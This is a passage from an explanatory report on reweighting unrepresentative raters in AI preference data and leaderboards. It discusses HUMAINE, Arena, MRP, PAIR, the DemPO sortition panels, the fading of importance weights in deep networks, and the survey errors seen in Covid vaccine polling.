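Age divided people most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Older people also declared more ties on the overall question (12.5%, compared with 9.7% in the youngest group). Some movement in rank is inevitable when models are nearly tied, so the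 average differences overstate how strongly groups disagree.

Prolific's later analysis, *The State of HUMAINE*, covers 51 models and 23,707 people up to June 2026. It reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in which qualities people weigh and how readily they pick a winner. Even so, models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Anthropic's Claude Opus models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific explains that slight tilts in individual judgments add up over thousands of votes, and that a small advantage can move a model several places in the middle of the table, where models are closely ranked. Population weights can therefore reorder a leaderboard even though the traits they are based on barely predict how any one person will vote.

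### Whether the weighting changed the ranking

None of these results measures the effect of the correction. Measuring it would require two overall rankings from the same votes, one with the census shares and one without, and Petrova and colleagues publish only the ranking with them. Differences between age groups show that weighting could matter, but how far it moved any model in the ranking also depends on how much the raters' shares differed from the population's. The dataset is public, so other researchers could run the comparison.

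Different weights probably would not have changed which model came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro led among older people in both countries, and Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), which describes an earlier release with 27 models, reports that demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. The models just below the top two had overlapping margins of error, so different weights could more easily have swapped them, although such a swap would mean little.

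Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found a similar pattern on a different kind of leaderboard by reweighting tasks instead of raters. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, Huang gave equal weight to each software project that supplied tasks. Of the 45 pairs among the ten leading systems, five had a clear winner whichever weights Huang used, one was clearly affected by the choice of weights, and 39 were too close to call. If preference leaderboards behave similarly, an honest correction will mainly show that many adjacent ranks were never secure.

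### Weaknesses in HUMAINE's design

The additive model assumes that being over 55 shifts a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their politics or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates. In the US, combinations of age and politics accounted for only 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups, and no combination differed from the additive prediction by more than two percentage points. In the UK, combinations of politics and ethnicity accounted for 50% of the variation. Some of that is probably noise, because a few groups were tiny, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, with only 26 observations.

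Tie rates are a weak test of whether interactions would change the ranking, because two groups can declare ties equally often and still favour different models.

MRP can include interactions and use partial pooling to keep estimates for small cells stable. Petrova and colleagues decided against this partly because the cells that combine all three traits had a median of only 105 observations. Their worry is reasonable because 28 models form 378 possible pairs, so a typical cell would average less than one observation per pair. They consider two-way interactions feasible and leave them to future work.

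The choice of traits may matter more. The model leaves out gender, education, income, and how much people use or trust AI. In Pew's tests of opt-in polls, described in the previous section, extra traits improved estimates far more than better methods did. A multilevel model uses its traits well, but it relies on ignorable selection as much as simple weighting does. If Prolific's older participants are unusually comfortable with technology, partial pooling will not reveal it.

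The results also cover only two countries. All three authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that recruited samples are better than open websites. On its page *Beyond Technical Evals*, the company advertises HUMAINE's raters as "a representative pool of real people". However, the paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and outsiders can reanalyse the data.

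### What can be reweighted on Arena

Arena's public data do not allow even this. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, studied about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Each vote is listed with its time, language and type of task, but nothing identifies the voter, and one person may have voted many times. An analyst can therefore give more weight to votes in French or less to votes about code, but nobody outside the company can use these records to give older people their proper weight or to limit the influence of an enthusiast who votes every day.

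Language seems worth correcting for. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate rankings for families of related languages, and the five leading models each moved an average of 5 to 14 places from their overall rank. xAI's Grok 4 came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Chance must account for part of this, because the smallest groups had only 50 votes with which to rank dozens of models, and the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had fitted it to. But random groups of votes produced less distinct rankings than language groups did, which suggests some of the difference is real. Without voter identities, the researchers could not tell disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person.

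Even a correction by language needs target shares, and the winner can depend on them. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example with three models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both of the others, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. In each group, 80% of speakers hold each preference. Model 1 beats both rivals if English speakers count for 51% of the total. If they count for 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, but model 1 still beats model 2 and model 2 still beats model 3, so no model beats both of the others.

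Khalaf and colleagues look for a mix of models that does as well as possible under the least favourable weights. They divided Arena votes into four language groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was the best choice for the pooled votes, but the mix that best protected the worst-served group also included models from DeepSeek, Meta and Anthropic. This approach suits cases where nobody can agree on the population shares. However, it does not produce a single ranking, and it cannot protect groups that the data do not identify.

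### Which raters drive an MRP estimate

Raking gives every rater a weight, so an analyst can see at once whether a few people dominate the result. MRP gives predictions for cells and no weights. The method in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* recovers weights by measuring how far the estimate would move if one rater's answer changed slightly:

weight = number of raters × (change in the estimate / change in the rater's answer)

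If the five-rater cell above belongs to a sample of 1,000 and contains 10% of the population, post-stratification gives each of its raters the ordinary weight of 20 (10% divided by 0.5%). With partial pooling, the cell's own average supplies only 29% of its estimate, so each rater's weight falls to about 6. The rest of the cell's weight is spread across the whole sample, because the remainder of the estimate comes from the overall average.

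In most MRP models the weights depend on people's answers, so they are accurate only for small changes in those answers, which is why they are called "locally" equivalent. They take little extra work to compute. Bayesian software fits a model by producing thousands of versions of it that are all plausible given the data. For a yes-or-no question and the usual logistic model, a person's weight is the sample size times the covariance, across those versions, between the person's predicted log-odds of saying yes and the population estimate. A person therefore has a large weight if the versions that give them a higher chance of saying yes also give a higher population estimate.

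Five national polls from 2004 asked 6,341 Americans about same-sex marriage, and 33% were in favour. Raking the sample to match California's population gave an estimate of 35% for the state, but MRP gave 46%. The weights help explain the gap. The MRP model included each person's state, which the raking did not, so it gave Californians much more influence. Respondents in many other states had negative weights overall, which raking never produces, so more support in those states would have lowered the estimate for California. This can happen because the model also uses how each state voted. Higher support in conservative states would weaken the link between voting Democratic and supporting same-sex marriage, and so reduce the prediction for a Democratic state. The extra detail made the MRP estimate less stable, with a standard deviation nearly three times that of the raked one.

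The weights can also show which groups are still out of proportion to the population after modeling. In the survey about changing names at marriage, they showed a mismatch for recently married women with postgraduate education, a combination the model had not included. Adding it improved the match but hardly changed the estimate, because the predictions for these women were already right on average. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check the model's predictions for that group, but it does not prove that the estimate is wrong.

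The approximation can be inaccurate when many answers change at once. In tests with altered answers, the weights predicted the new estimate well for the name-change survey but badly for the same-sex marriage polls. An analyst who wants to use the weights for larger changes can first test them by altering some answers, refitting the model and comparing the new estimate with the prediction.

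## Putting the weights into training

Reweighting votes can change an average or a leaderboard, but to change how a model behaves, a developer has to use the weights in training. Training adjusts a model in many small steps to lower a number called the loss, averaged over the training examples. For preference data, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. A choice given a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one given 10% has a loss of 2.3. Every comparison normally counts equally, so a group that supplies 5% of the comparisons has roughly 5% of the influence.

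### Copying, multiplying or selecting

A developer can carry rater weights into training in three ways:

- Copy the judgments of underrepresented raters until their group has its proper share of the dataset.
- Multiply the loss on each judgment by its rater's weight.
- Train only on a subset of raters who match the target population.

Copying comparisons and multiplying their losses by weights have nearly the same effect, since a comparison that appears seven times adds as much to the total loss as one with a weight of 7. Copying works with any training software, but it allows only whole-number weights and enlarges the dataset. Selecting a subset discards data but lets all the remaining raters count equally.

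In the three-age-group example, 63% of the 1,000 raters preferred response A, but weighting lowers A's share to 49%. A reward model trained only on these votes has the lowest loss when its predicted probability for A equals A's share of the votes. A's score therefore ends up 0.53 points above B's with an unweighted loss (log(0.63/0.37) = 0.53), but 0.04 points below B's with a weighted one.

A weighted loss makes the data more representative only if the weights come from population shares, and many weighting schemes have other aims. *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* fits reward models to PRISM ratings from seven countries, including Chile and Israel, and takes its weights from an existing "global" reward model. If the global model scores the rater's preferred response higher, the judgment gets a weight of 1. If it scores the rejected response two points higher, the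 weight is e^(−2), or 0.14. This is meant to reduce the influence of extreme judgments, such as a preference for a rude or garbled response, but it also reduces the influence of a country's raters wherever they differ most from the global model. With one of the two reward models tested, average accuracy on unseen judgments was 61.1% with these weights and 62.1% without them.

Weights can also change during training. One comparison method in *BA-DPO* (2026) increases the weight of the group with the highest current loss at every step. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, one step of the size used there moves the weights to about 55% and 45%. This protects whichever group the model currently fits worst, regardless of its population share. Another comparison method in the study moves weight away from the rater with the highest loss, which makes sense only if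 disagreement is a sign of error.

### Raters who supply different numbers of comparisons

Population weights apply to people, but training runs on comparisons. A rater who supplied 50 comparisons has ten times the influence of one who supplied five, unless the developer first averages each rater's losses:

rater's average loss = sum of losses on the rater's comparisons / N

training loss = sum of (w × rater's average loss) / sum of w

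Here N is the number of comparisons the rater supplied and w is the rater's weight. Without the division by N, a group's influence would also depend on how many comparisons each of its raters supplied. If older raters each supplied half as many as everyone else, a weight that correctly adjusts for the number of older raters would give them only half the intended influence relative to other groups.

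Dividing each rater's weight by their number of comparisons makes the weights on individual comparisons more unequal. In the three-age-group example, an older rater has a weight of 7 and a young one 0.43. If the older rater supplied five comparisons and the young one 50, each of the older rater's comparisons counts 163 times as much as each of the young rater's. A few careless clicks by an infrequent rater can then have a large effect. A developer who mainly wants to learn about qualities people agree on, such as fluency, may reasonably prefer to count every comparison equally.

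### PAIR and copied labels

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested copying on judgments of offensive language. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. Suppose that nine raters label each tweet. Six belong to type A and three to type B, but the population is half A and half B. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate post-stratification weights. Type A gets 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 and type B gets 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5.
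2. Multiply all the weights by one constant, so that they are close to convenient whole numbers. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 1 and 2.
3. Round the weights and use each label that many times. Type A's labels appear once and type B's twice, which makes six of each.

The choice of constant matters when the weights are rounded. In the three-age-group example, the weights 0.43, 1.4 and 7 would round to 0, 1 and 7, which would remove every young rater. Multiplying the weights by 7/3 before rounding gives 1, 3 and 16. The groups then make up 31%, 33% and 36% of the data, close to their targets of 30%, 35% and 35%, but the dataset grows from 1,000 judgments to 2,250.

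Copying labels adds no information. Nine labels with weights of 1 and 2 are equivalent to eight equally weighted ones under Kish's formula, even though the dataset lists twelve after copying.

Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 English-language tweets that people had labelled in an earlier study, but they simulated the difference between the two types of rater. For each tweet, they took the share of 12 real raters who had called it offensive. They lowered this share by a fixed amount, called the bias, for type A and raised it by the same amount for type B, then used the results as probabilities to draw new labels at random. The bias ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. With a bias of 0.20, a tweet that half of the real raters found offensive would offend 30% of type A and 70% of type B.

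They trained a language model called RoBERTa to recognise offensive tweets, using four versions of the data:

| Training data | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, 9 labels | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

The main measure was calibration, the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of the original raters who said so. Calibration was worse with unbalanced data and declined further as the bias grew, but with PAIR it stayed close to the result for representative data at every level of bias.

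The F1 score, which measures how well a model's yes-or-no verdicts identify the offensive tweets, barely differed between the four versions. This is unsurprising, because a six-to-three mix lowers the average label by a third of the bias, or 10 percentage points at most. A tweet that 70% of the population finds offensive then appears to offend 60%, so the verdict is still yes. The verdict changes only for tweets close to the dividing line. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the effect of an unbalanced pool. The same applies to a reward model, because later training depends on the gap between two scores as well as on which is higher.

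For hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the labels, PAIR brought no clear improvement. Across a wide range of bias, the model trained on representative data was the worst calibrated of the four. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation. The design alone could produce this result. If none of the original raters called a tweet hateful, type A's probability cannot fall below zero, but a bias of 0.20 raises type B's to 20%. A balanced pool then averages 10%, while calibration is still measured against 0%. The six-to-three pool averages 6.7%, so it scores better despite being unrepresentative. When the researchers repeated the test on tweets that had divided the original raters fairly evenly, where this problem does not arise, PAIR showed signs of helping with hate speech too.

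The experiment shows that copying works when its assumptions hold. In the simulation, every difference between raters depended on their type, and PAIR weighted by exactly that type, so the assumption of ignorable selection held by construction. Real raters differ for reasons nobody recorded. The experiment also used only one random draw of each dataset, so some of the small differences between versions may be due to chance.

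### Panels chosen by lottery

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, works with real differences between raters. Its method, originally called DemPO (Democratic Preference Optimization), borrows from citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public chosen at random (a process called sortition) deliberate on a policy.

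Organisers of a citizens' assembly face a similar problem to a developer with a skewed pool of raters. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 2% to 5% of the people invited typically agree to take part, and some groups agree more often than others. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as a minimum and maximum number of women, and choose a panel of volunteers that meets them all. Ideally every volunteer would have the same chance of selection, but correcting the pool's skew requires giving people from scarce groups a higher chance. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) addresses this conflict between representative panels and equal chances.

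DemPO uses LEXIMIN, an algorithm from that 2021 work. LEXIMIN finds a lottery over the panels that satisfy the quotas, making the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. DemPO applied it to PRISM with panels of 145 people and quotas on seven traits, based on US population figures. A group that makes up 20% of the population had to fill between 18% and 22% of the panel. Like raking, quotas on separate traits do not control combinations of those traits.

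The lottery leads to two training schemes. Hard Panel draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. Soft Panel trains on everyone's comparisons and weights each rater by their chance of being on the panel. Both use DPO and average each rater's losses before combining them across raters.

### Why a selection probability can be a weight

Inverse-probability weighting and Soft Panel both give overrepresented groups less weight, but they use different selection probabilities. Inverse-probability weighting uses the chance of getting from the population into the sample. This chance is high for overrepresented groups, so the weight falls as the chance rises. In Soft Panel, the weight rises with the chance of being drawn from the existing pool in the panel lottery, which the quotas make low for overrepresented groups.

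The three-age-group example makes this clear. A panel of 100 that matches the population needs 30 young, 35 middle-aged and 35 older people.

| Age group | In the pool | On the panel | Chance of selection | Post-stratification weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 700 | 30 | 4.3% | 0.43 |
| Middle-aged | 250 | 35 | 14% | 1.4 |
| Older | 50 | 35 | 70% | 7 |

The chances of selection are exactly proportional to the weights. Flanigan and colleagues' 2020 algorithm uses this relation directly. If a person joins the pool with probability q, the algorithm selects them from it with probability nearly proportional to 1/q, so everyone has about the same overall chance of reaching the panel. Flanigan and colleagues describe this as a form of reweighting. LEXIMIN does not estimate q, but its quotas shift the probabilities in the same direction.

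Unlike ordinary weights, panel probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the largest possible weight depends on the size of the panel. When 145 people come from a pool of 1,394, the average chance of selection is 10.4%, so nobody can count for more than 9.6 times the average. This limit works like trimming, except that if a group is too small to fill its quota, no panel can meet the quotas. In the example above, a panel of 200 would need 70 older people, but the pool has only 50.

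The two training schemes are closely related mathematically. Let L be a rater's average loss, π their chance of being on the panel, and k the size of the panel. A rater adds L/k to the Hard Panel loss when selected and nothing otherwise, which averages π × L/k over all possible panels. Adding up the raters gives

expected Hard Panel loss = sum of (π × L) / k

The probabilities add up to k because every panel has k members. The right-hand side is therefore the weighted average that Soft Panel minimises, so Soft Panel trains on the average of all the panels that Hard Panel could draw.

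### DemPO's results

The detailed figures here come from the study's first version (February 2026). The researchers trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the two panel schemes, they trained on all of PRISM without weights (Full) and on PRISM's own subset balanced to the US census (US-Rep).

The evaluation used a "constitution" of 75 principles for AI that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, and each trained model answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to each question from best to worst five times, with the answers shuffled each time.

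The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter models. Each model's score is the average number of the other four models it beat. Every model received the same fixed amount of training, which determined the number of passes.

| Training data | Comparisons | Raters | Passes through the data | Score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 5,737 | 145 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 9,541 | 230 | about 12 | 2.12 |
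| Soft Panel | 57,750 | 1,394 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full | 57,750 | 1,394 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | None | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, Soft Panel beat Full 52.0% of the time, while Hard Panel beat Full 61.8% of the time and US-Rep 57.6% of the time. The order was the same for the smaller models, and the gap between Soft Panel and Full grew with model size.

Comparing Soft Panel with Full is the cleanest test of weighting, because the two models had the same data and number of updates and differed only in the weighting. The benefit is small but real by the study's measure, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The interval accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs, which could matter for a difference of this size.

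### Why Hard Panel did better

Better representation cannot explain why Hard Panel has a larger lead than reweighting, because the two schemes have the same objective on average. If anything, a single panel should do slightly worse, because drawing it adds random variation and discards 90% of the comparisons.

The researchers suggest that LEXIMIN may protect people with rare combinations of traits and limit the influence of individual quirks. That might help explain the lead over US-Rep, whose members were chosen differently, but it can't explain the lead over Soft Panel, which takes its weights from the same lottery.

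The result could be due to luck. The researchers drew only one panel, and its 145 members may have written better prompts or judged more consistently than most. Repeating the comparison with models of other sizes does not rule this out if they all trained on the same panel's data. Repeating it with several panels drawn from the same lottery would show how much the result varies.

Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model received 3,538 updates, so Hard Panel's model went through its comparisons about 20 times, while the models trained on the full data went through theirs twice. The ranking in the table follows the number of passes as closely as it follows representativeness. All the models started from versions of Llama that had not been trained to hold a conversation, so extra passes over a small set of examples may have produced answers that GPT-5.2 rated as better formed.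 Training a model on data from 145 randomly chosen raters, with the same number of updates, would separate the effect of repetition from that of the quotas.

The researchers checked whether Hard Panel won because training had changed its model more. Its parameters had moved 17% further from their starting point than Soft Panel's. When they retrained it with 2,200 updates, the change was roughly the same as Soft Panel's, and Hard Panel still came first, scoring 2.44 against 2.01. The size of the change is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, 2,200 updates still amount to about 12 passes through the panel's data, so the check does not rule out repetition as the reason Hard Panel won.

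Per-batch scaling may also have weakened Soft Panel slightly. Training processes comparisons in small batches, and the researchers divided each batch's weighted loss by its total weight to keep the updates similar in size. If a batch contained only one comparison, that comparison's weight would cancel out completely. The number of updates implies about 32 comparisons per update, so the weights should lose little of their effect, unless the software applied the division to smaller pieces of each batch.

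The panel was also only partly American. Its quotas came from US figures, but the researchers drew members from PRISM's worldwide pool because a larger pool made the quotas easier to meet. Only 56 of the 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the UK. A British Protestant could therefore fill a place meant for an American one. This assumes that people with the same recorded traits have the same preferences in both countries. The correction did not control for nationality, yet this panel beat a subset that PRISM's creators had drawn from Americans, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it won by representing Americans better.

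The constitution is a reasonable outside standard because it came from different people than the training data did. But the test relies on one language model, GPT-5.2, to rank how well answers fit the principles. Its repeated rankings agreed well, and it favoured longer answers only slightly. Neither result shows that Americans would have ranked the answers the same way.

The latest version of the study tests other weighting functions and panel sizes, and adds a second preference dataset. It concludes that the correction is "useful but dataset-dependent". Hard Panel performs best on PRISM, but Soft Panel is more competitive when selecting a panel means discarding much higher-quality data. This is a reason for developers with small or uneven datasets to try weighting before discarding comparisons.

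### Weights that fade during training

Large neural networks pose a further problem for weighted losses. A simple statistical model can't fit every example, and the weights determine where it makes errors. A large network often has enough parameters to fit every training example perfectly. Once it does, there is no training error left for the weights to shift from one group to another.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks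 with the same weighting but different random starting points (78%).

They found the same pattern in BERT, a language model they trained to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the effect of the weights took a long time to fade. Developers usually train BERT for three or four passes through the data, and with the most extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle.

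The shape of the loss explains much of this. Let m be the score gap in favour of the correct answer. When m is large, the usual loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 7 therefore has the same effect as reducing the gap by log 7, or 1.9 points. This reduction matters when typical gaps are two or three points, but hardly at all when they reach 100. The gaps can keep growing because a wider gap always lowers the loss a little more.

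For simple linear models, training provably converges to the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes, and that boundary depends only on the positions of the nearest examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that a whole-number weight is equivalent to copying an example, and copies do not move the boundary because they sit exactly where the original did. Copying labels, as PAIR does, therefore does not avoid the problem. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended this theory to deep networks. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that convergence in the linear case is logarithmic, so halving the remaining distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps. This is consistent with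 how slowly the weights faded in practice.

Later work also explains why weights help early in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of the other two. With an unweighted loss, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training reaches the same solution with or without weights, but weighting lets the network learn about rare and common classes at the same speed.

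Developers have several ways to keep the weights effective:

- Stop training early, before the network fits everything.
- Penalise large parameters, which prevents the score gaps from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that this restores part of the effect. The strength of the penalty then influences how much the weights matter, though, and nobody has a principled way to choose it.
- Change the loss. Wang and colleagues replaced its exponential tail with one like 1/m. A weight of 7 then has the effect of dividing the gap by seven, which matters however large the gap becomes. This improved accuracy by up to 9% over the usual weighted loss. In one case that they analysed, the best weights were the cubes of the ordinary ones, so population weights may need adjusting too.
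- Leave examples out. Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of one class clearly changed the network's predictions, and that weights did not undo the change.

That last result may help explain Hard Panel's success, since a rater who is not in the dataset has no influence however long training lasts. But it probably isn't the main reason, because Soft Panel's model made only two passes through the data, and weights still had a strong effect at that stage in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

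### Comparisons that only one rater judged

The risk that the weights' effect will fade depends on how often raters judge the same item. PAIR's tweets each had at least nine labels, and these often conflicted. When one rater calls a tweet offensive and another calls it harmless, no model can match both labels. Its best prediction is the share of raters who call the tweet offensive, and the weights determine that share no matter how long training lasts.

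Preference datasets seldom contain such direct conflicts. PRISM's participants wrote their own messages, so hardly any two of them compared the same responses. Suppose a young rater prefers a blunt answer to one political question and an older rater prefers a diplomatic answer to another. A large enough model can memorise both choices. Giving the older rater a weight of 7 will not change the final result on either question, and its effect on the model's answer to a third question may fade. DPO can have the same problem because it uses the same kind of logistic loss. Its β setting rescales the score gap, but when a comparison has only one judgment, a wider gap still always lowers the loss.

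None of these experiments used preference data, so it is uncertain how quickly the effect of rater weights fades in a modern language model. Making only a few passes through the data, as is usual, should preserve much of the effect. Repeating a small dataset many times is riskier, as is training until the model predicts nearly every recorded choice. If a developer is already collecting new comparisons, having raters from several groups judge some of the same ones would create the direct conflicts that keep the weights effective.

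The developer can also check whether the weights worked by holding back some raters' comparisons and measuring how well the model predicts them, with each rater weighted to match the population. An unweighted test can hide the benefit. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) compared health prediction models trained with and without survey weights, and the two performed about equally well on an unweighted test. Weighting the test changed the results more, and more consistently, than weighting the training did. If a team can make only one change, the study recommends weighting the evaluation rather than the training.

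## When recorded traits do not explain who took part

Weighting gave the right answer of 49% in the three-age-group example because the 50 older raters answered as other older people would. Suppose instead that these raters are unusually keen on technology, and that 60% of them prefer response A. Only 30% of older people in general prefer A, so the true figure for the population is still 49%. The weighted estimate becomes

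0.30 × 70% + 0.35 × 50% + 0.35 × 60% = 59.5%

The unweighted figure would be 64.5%, and the weights remove only a third of the error. The margin of error is about five points, so an analyst would conclude that the population clearly prefers A. Recruiting ten times as many raters in the same way would cut the margin to less than two points but leave the estimate unchanged.

### What ignorable selection requires

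Let x stand for a person's recorded traits and y for their answer, and let R equal 1 if they take part. Selection is ignorable if

P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1 | x)

This means that among people with the same recorded traits, the chance of taking part does not depend on which answer they would give.

The example's population of one million adults includes 350,000 older people, of whom 105,000 prefer A and 245,000 prefer B. Thirty of those who prefer A became raters, or 1 in 3,500, compared with only 20 of those who prefer B, or 1 in 12,250. The correct weights would therefore be 3.5 for older raters who prefer A and 12.25 for those who prefer B, but post-stratification gives every older rater a weight of 7. Calculating the correct weights requires already knowing how many older people prefer A.

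Recording another trait can solve the problem if that trait accounts for the difference. Suppose that 20% of older people are keen on technology, and that 70% of these prefer A, compared with 20% of the rest. If 40 of the 50 older raters are keen, this produces exactly the figures above. An analyst who had asked raters about technology, and who knew what share of older people are keen on it, could split the older group in two and recover the 49%. But the estimate would be much less precise, because each of the ten older raters who are not keen would get a weight of 28, and the effective sample size would fall from 326 to about 117.

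If the trait is missing, the analyst can try to model how taking part depends on the answer. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples*, use the formula

P(R = 1 | x, y) = 1 / [1 + exp(α + βx + γy)]

Selection is ignorable when γ is zero. The analyst can estimate γ using an instrumental variable, here a recorded trait that predicts people's answers but does not directly affect whether they take part. Suppose half of all older people have such a trait, and 50% of those with it prefer A, compared with 10% of those without it. If preferring A makes people 3.5 times as likely to take part, 64% of the older raters will have the trait instead of 50%, and the analyst can detect the selection from this excess.

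The inference goes wrong if the trait also affects participation directly, and the data may not show whether it does. A suitable trait is hard to think of for preference data, because education, politics and experience with AI could plausibly influence who signs up.

### Meng's decomposition of the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three factors:

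sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

- ρ measures data quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part (1 or 0) and the answer.
- √((N − n) / n) measures data quantity, where n is the size of the sample and N that of the population.
- σ measures the difficulty of the problem. It is the standard deviation of answers in the population, and it is zero if everybody agrees.

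To prove the formula, let f be n/N, the share of the population in the sample. The sample average is the population average of R × y, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of y leaves the covariance of R and y, divided by f. The covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, because √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of R. Dividing by f gives the formula.

With the technology-minded older raters, the unweighted error is 15.5 points. One person in a thousand takes part, so the second factor is √999, or 31.6. Since σ is 0.5, a correlation ρ of only 0.0098 is enough to produce that error.

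Random sampling keeps ρ to around 1/√N. The size of the population then nearly cancels out, which is why a random sample of 1,000 people serves about as well for a large country as for a small one. When people select themselves, ρ has no reason to shrink as the population grows. A random sample of m people has an average squared error of about σ²/m, so a self-selected sample is worth a random sample of size

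m = n / [(N − n) × ρ²]

Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for whether people said they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, is only as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

Kish's effective sample size of 326 for the weighted example does not account for bias. With the remaining bias of 10.5 points included, the 1,000 raters give an estimate about as accurate as one from 21 randomly chosen people, and 10,000 such raters would be equivalent to fewer than 23. But an analyst can't calculate this without the true population average, because ρ depends on the answers of people who did not take part.

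### Vaccine surveys that were confidently wrong

Covid vaccination in the United States was a rare case in which survey results could be checked against an official count, because health authorities recorded doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

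| Survey | Typical number of answers | Traits used in weighting | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Mainly age, gender and state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, state, household size | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Age, gender, education, race, region, urban or rural area, income, and politics in some waves | 4.2 points |

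The two large surveys overestimated vaccination, and their margins of error almost never included the official figure. In April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers were no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey's 95% interval included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Its organisers recruited the panel from a random sample of postal addresses and supplied tablets and internet access to members who had none. Weighting raised its variance by only 10% to 20%, but more than quadrupled the Census survey's variance. Bradley and colleagues therefore attribute the smallest survey's accuracy more to recruitment than to later adjustment.

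Missing traits explain part of the failure. The Facebook survey's weights left out education and race, so people without a degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But the Census survey weighted on both traits and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Partisanship may account for some of the remaining error, since other research has linked it to both vaccination and answering surveys.

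This kind of bias can distort rankings, which matters for leaderboards because their purpose is to compare models. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking, though this rose to 0.78 by May.

Reinhart and Tibshirani, from the Facebook survey's own team, object in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that the survey did well at the purposes it was built for. They also point out that Meng's framework covers only a survey's estimate of a population average and does not allow for measurement error, such as people who wrongly say they are vaccinated. Both objections are fair, and false answers may account for some of the 17 points. But this defence is less helpful for preference data, because the developer usually wants a population average.

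Later studies found similar problems elsewhere. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the Facebook survey's weighted estimates in India were off by 37 points on average, while a poll about a tenth of its size was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* covers 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59. The error was too large to be due to chance in 29 of them, and the median error was 9.8 points.

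Vaccination was politically divisive, so the problem may be worse there than in most judgments of chatbots. But raters' choices have no official count against which researchers could check for the error, as they could with vaccination.

### How much demographic traits explain

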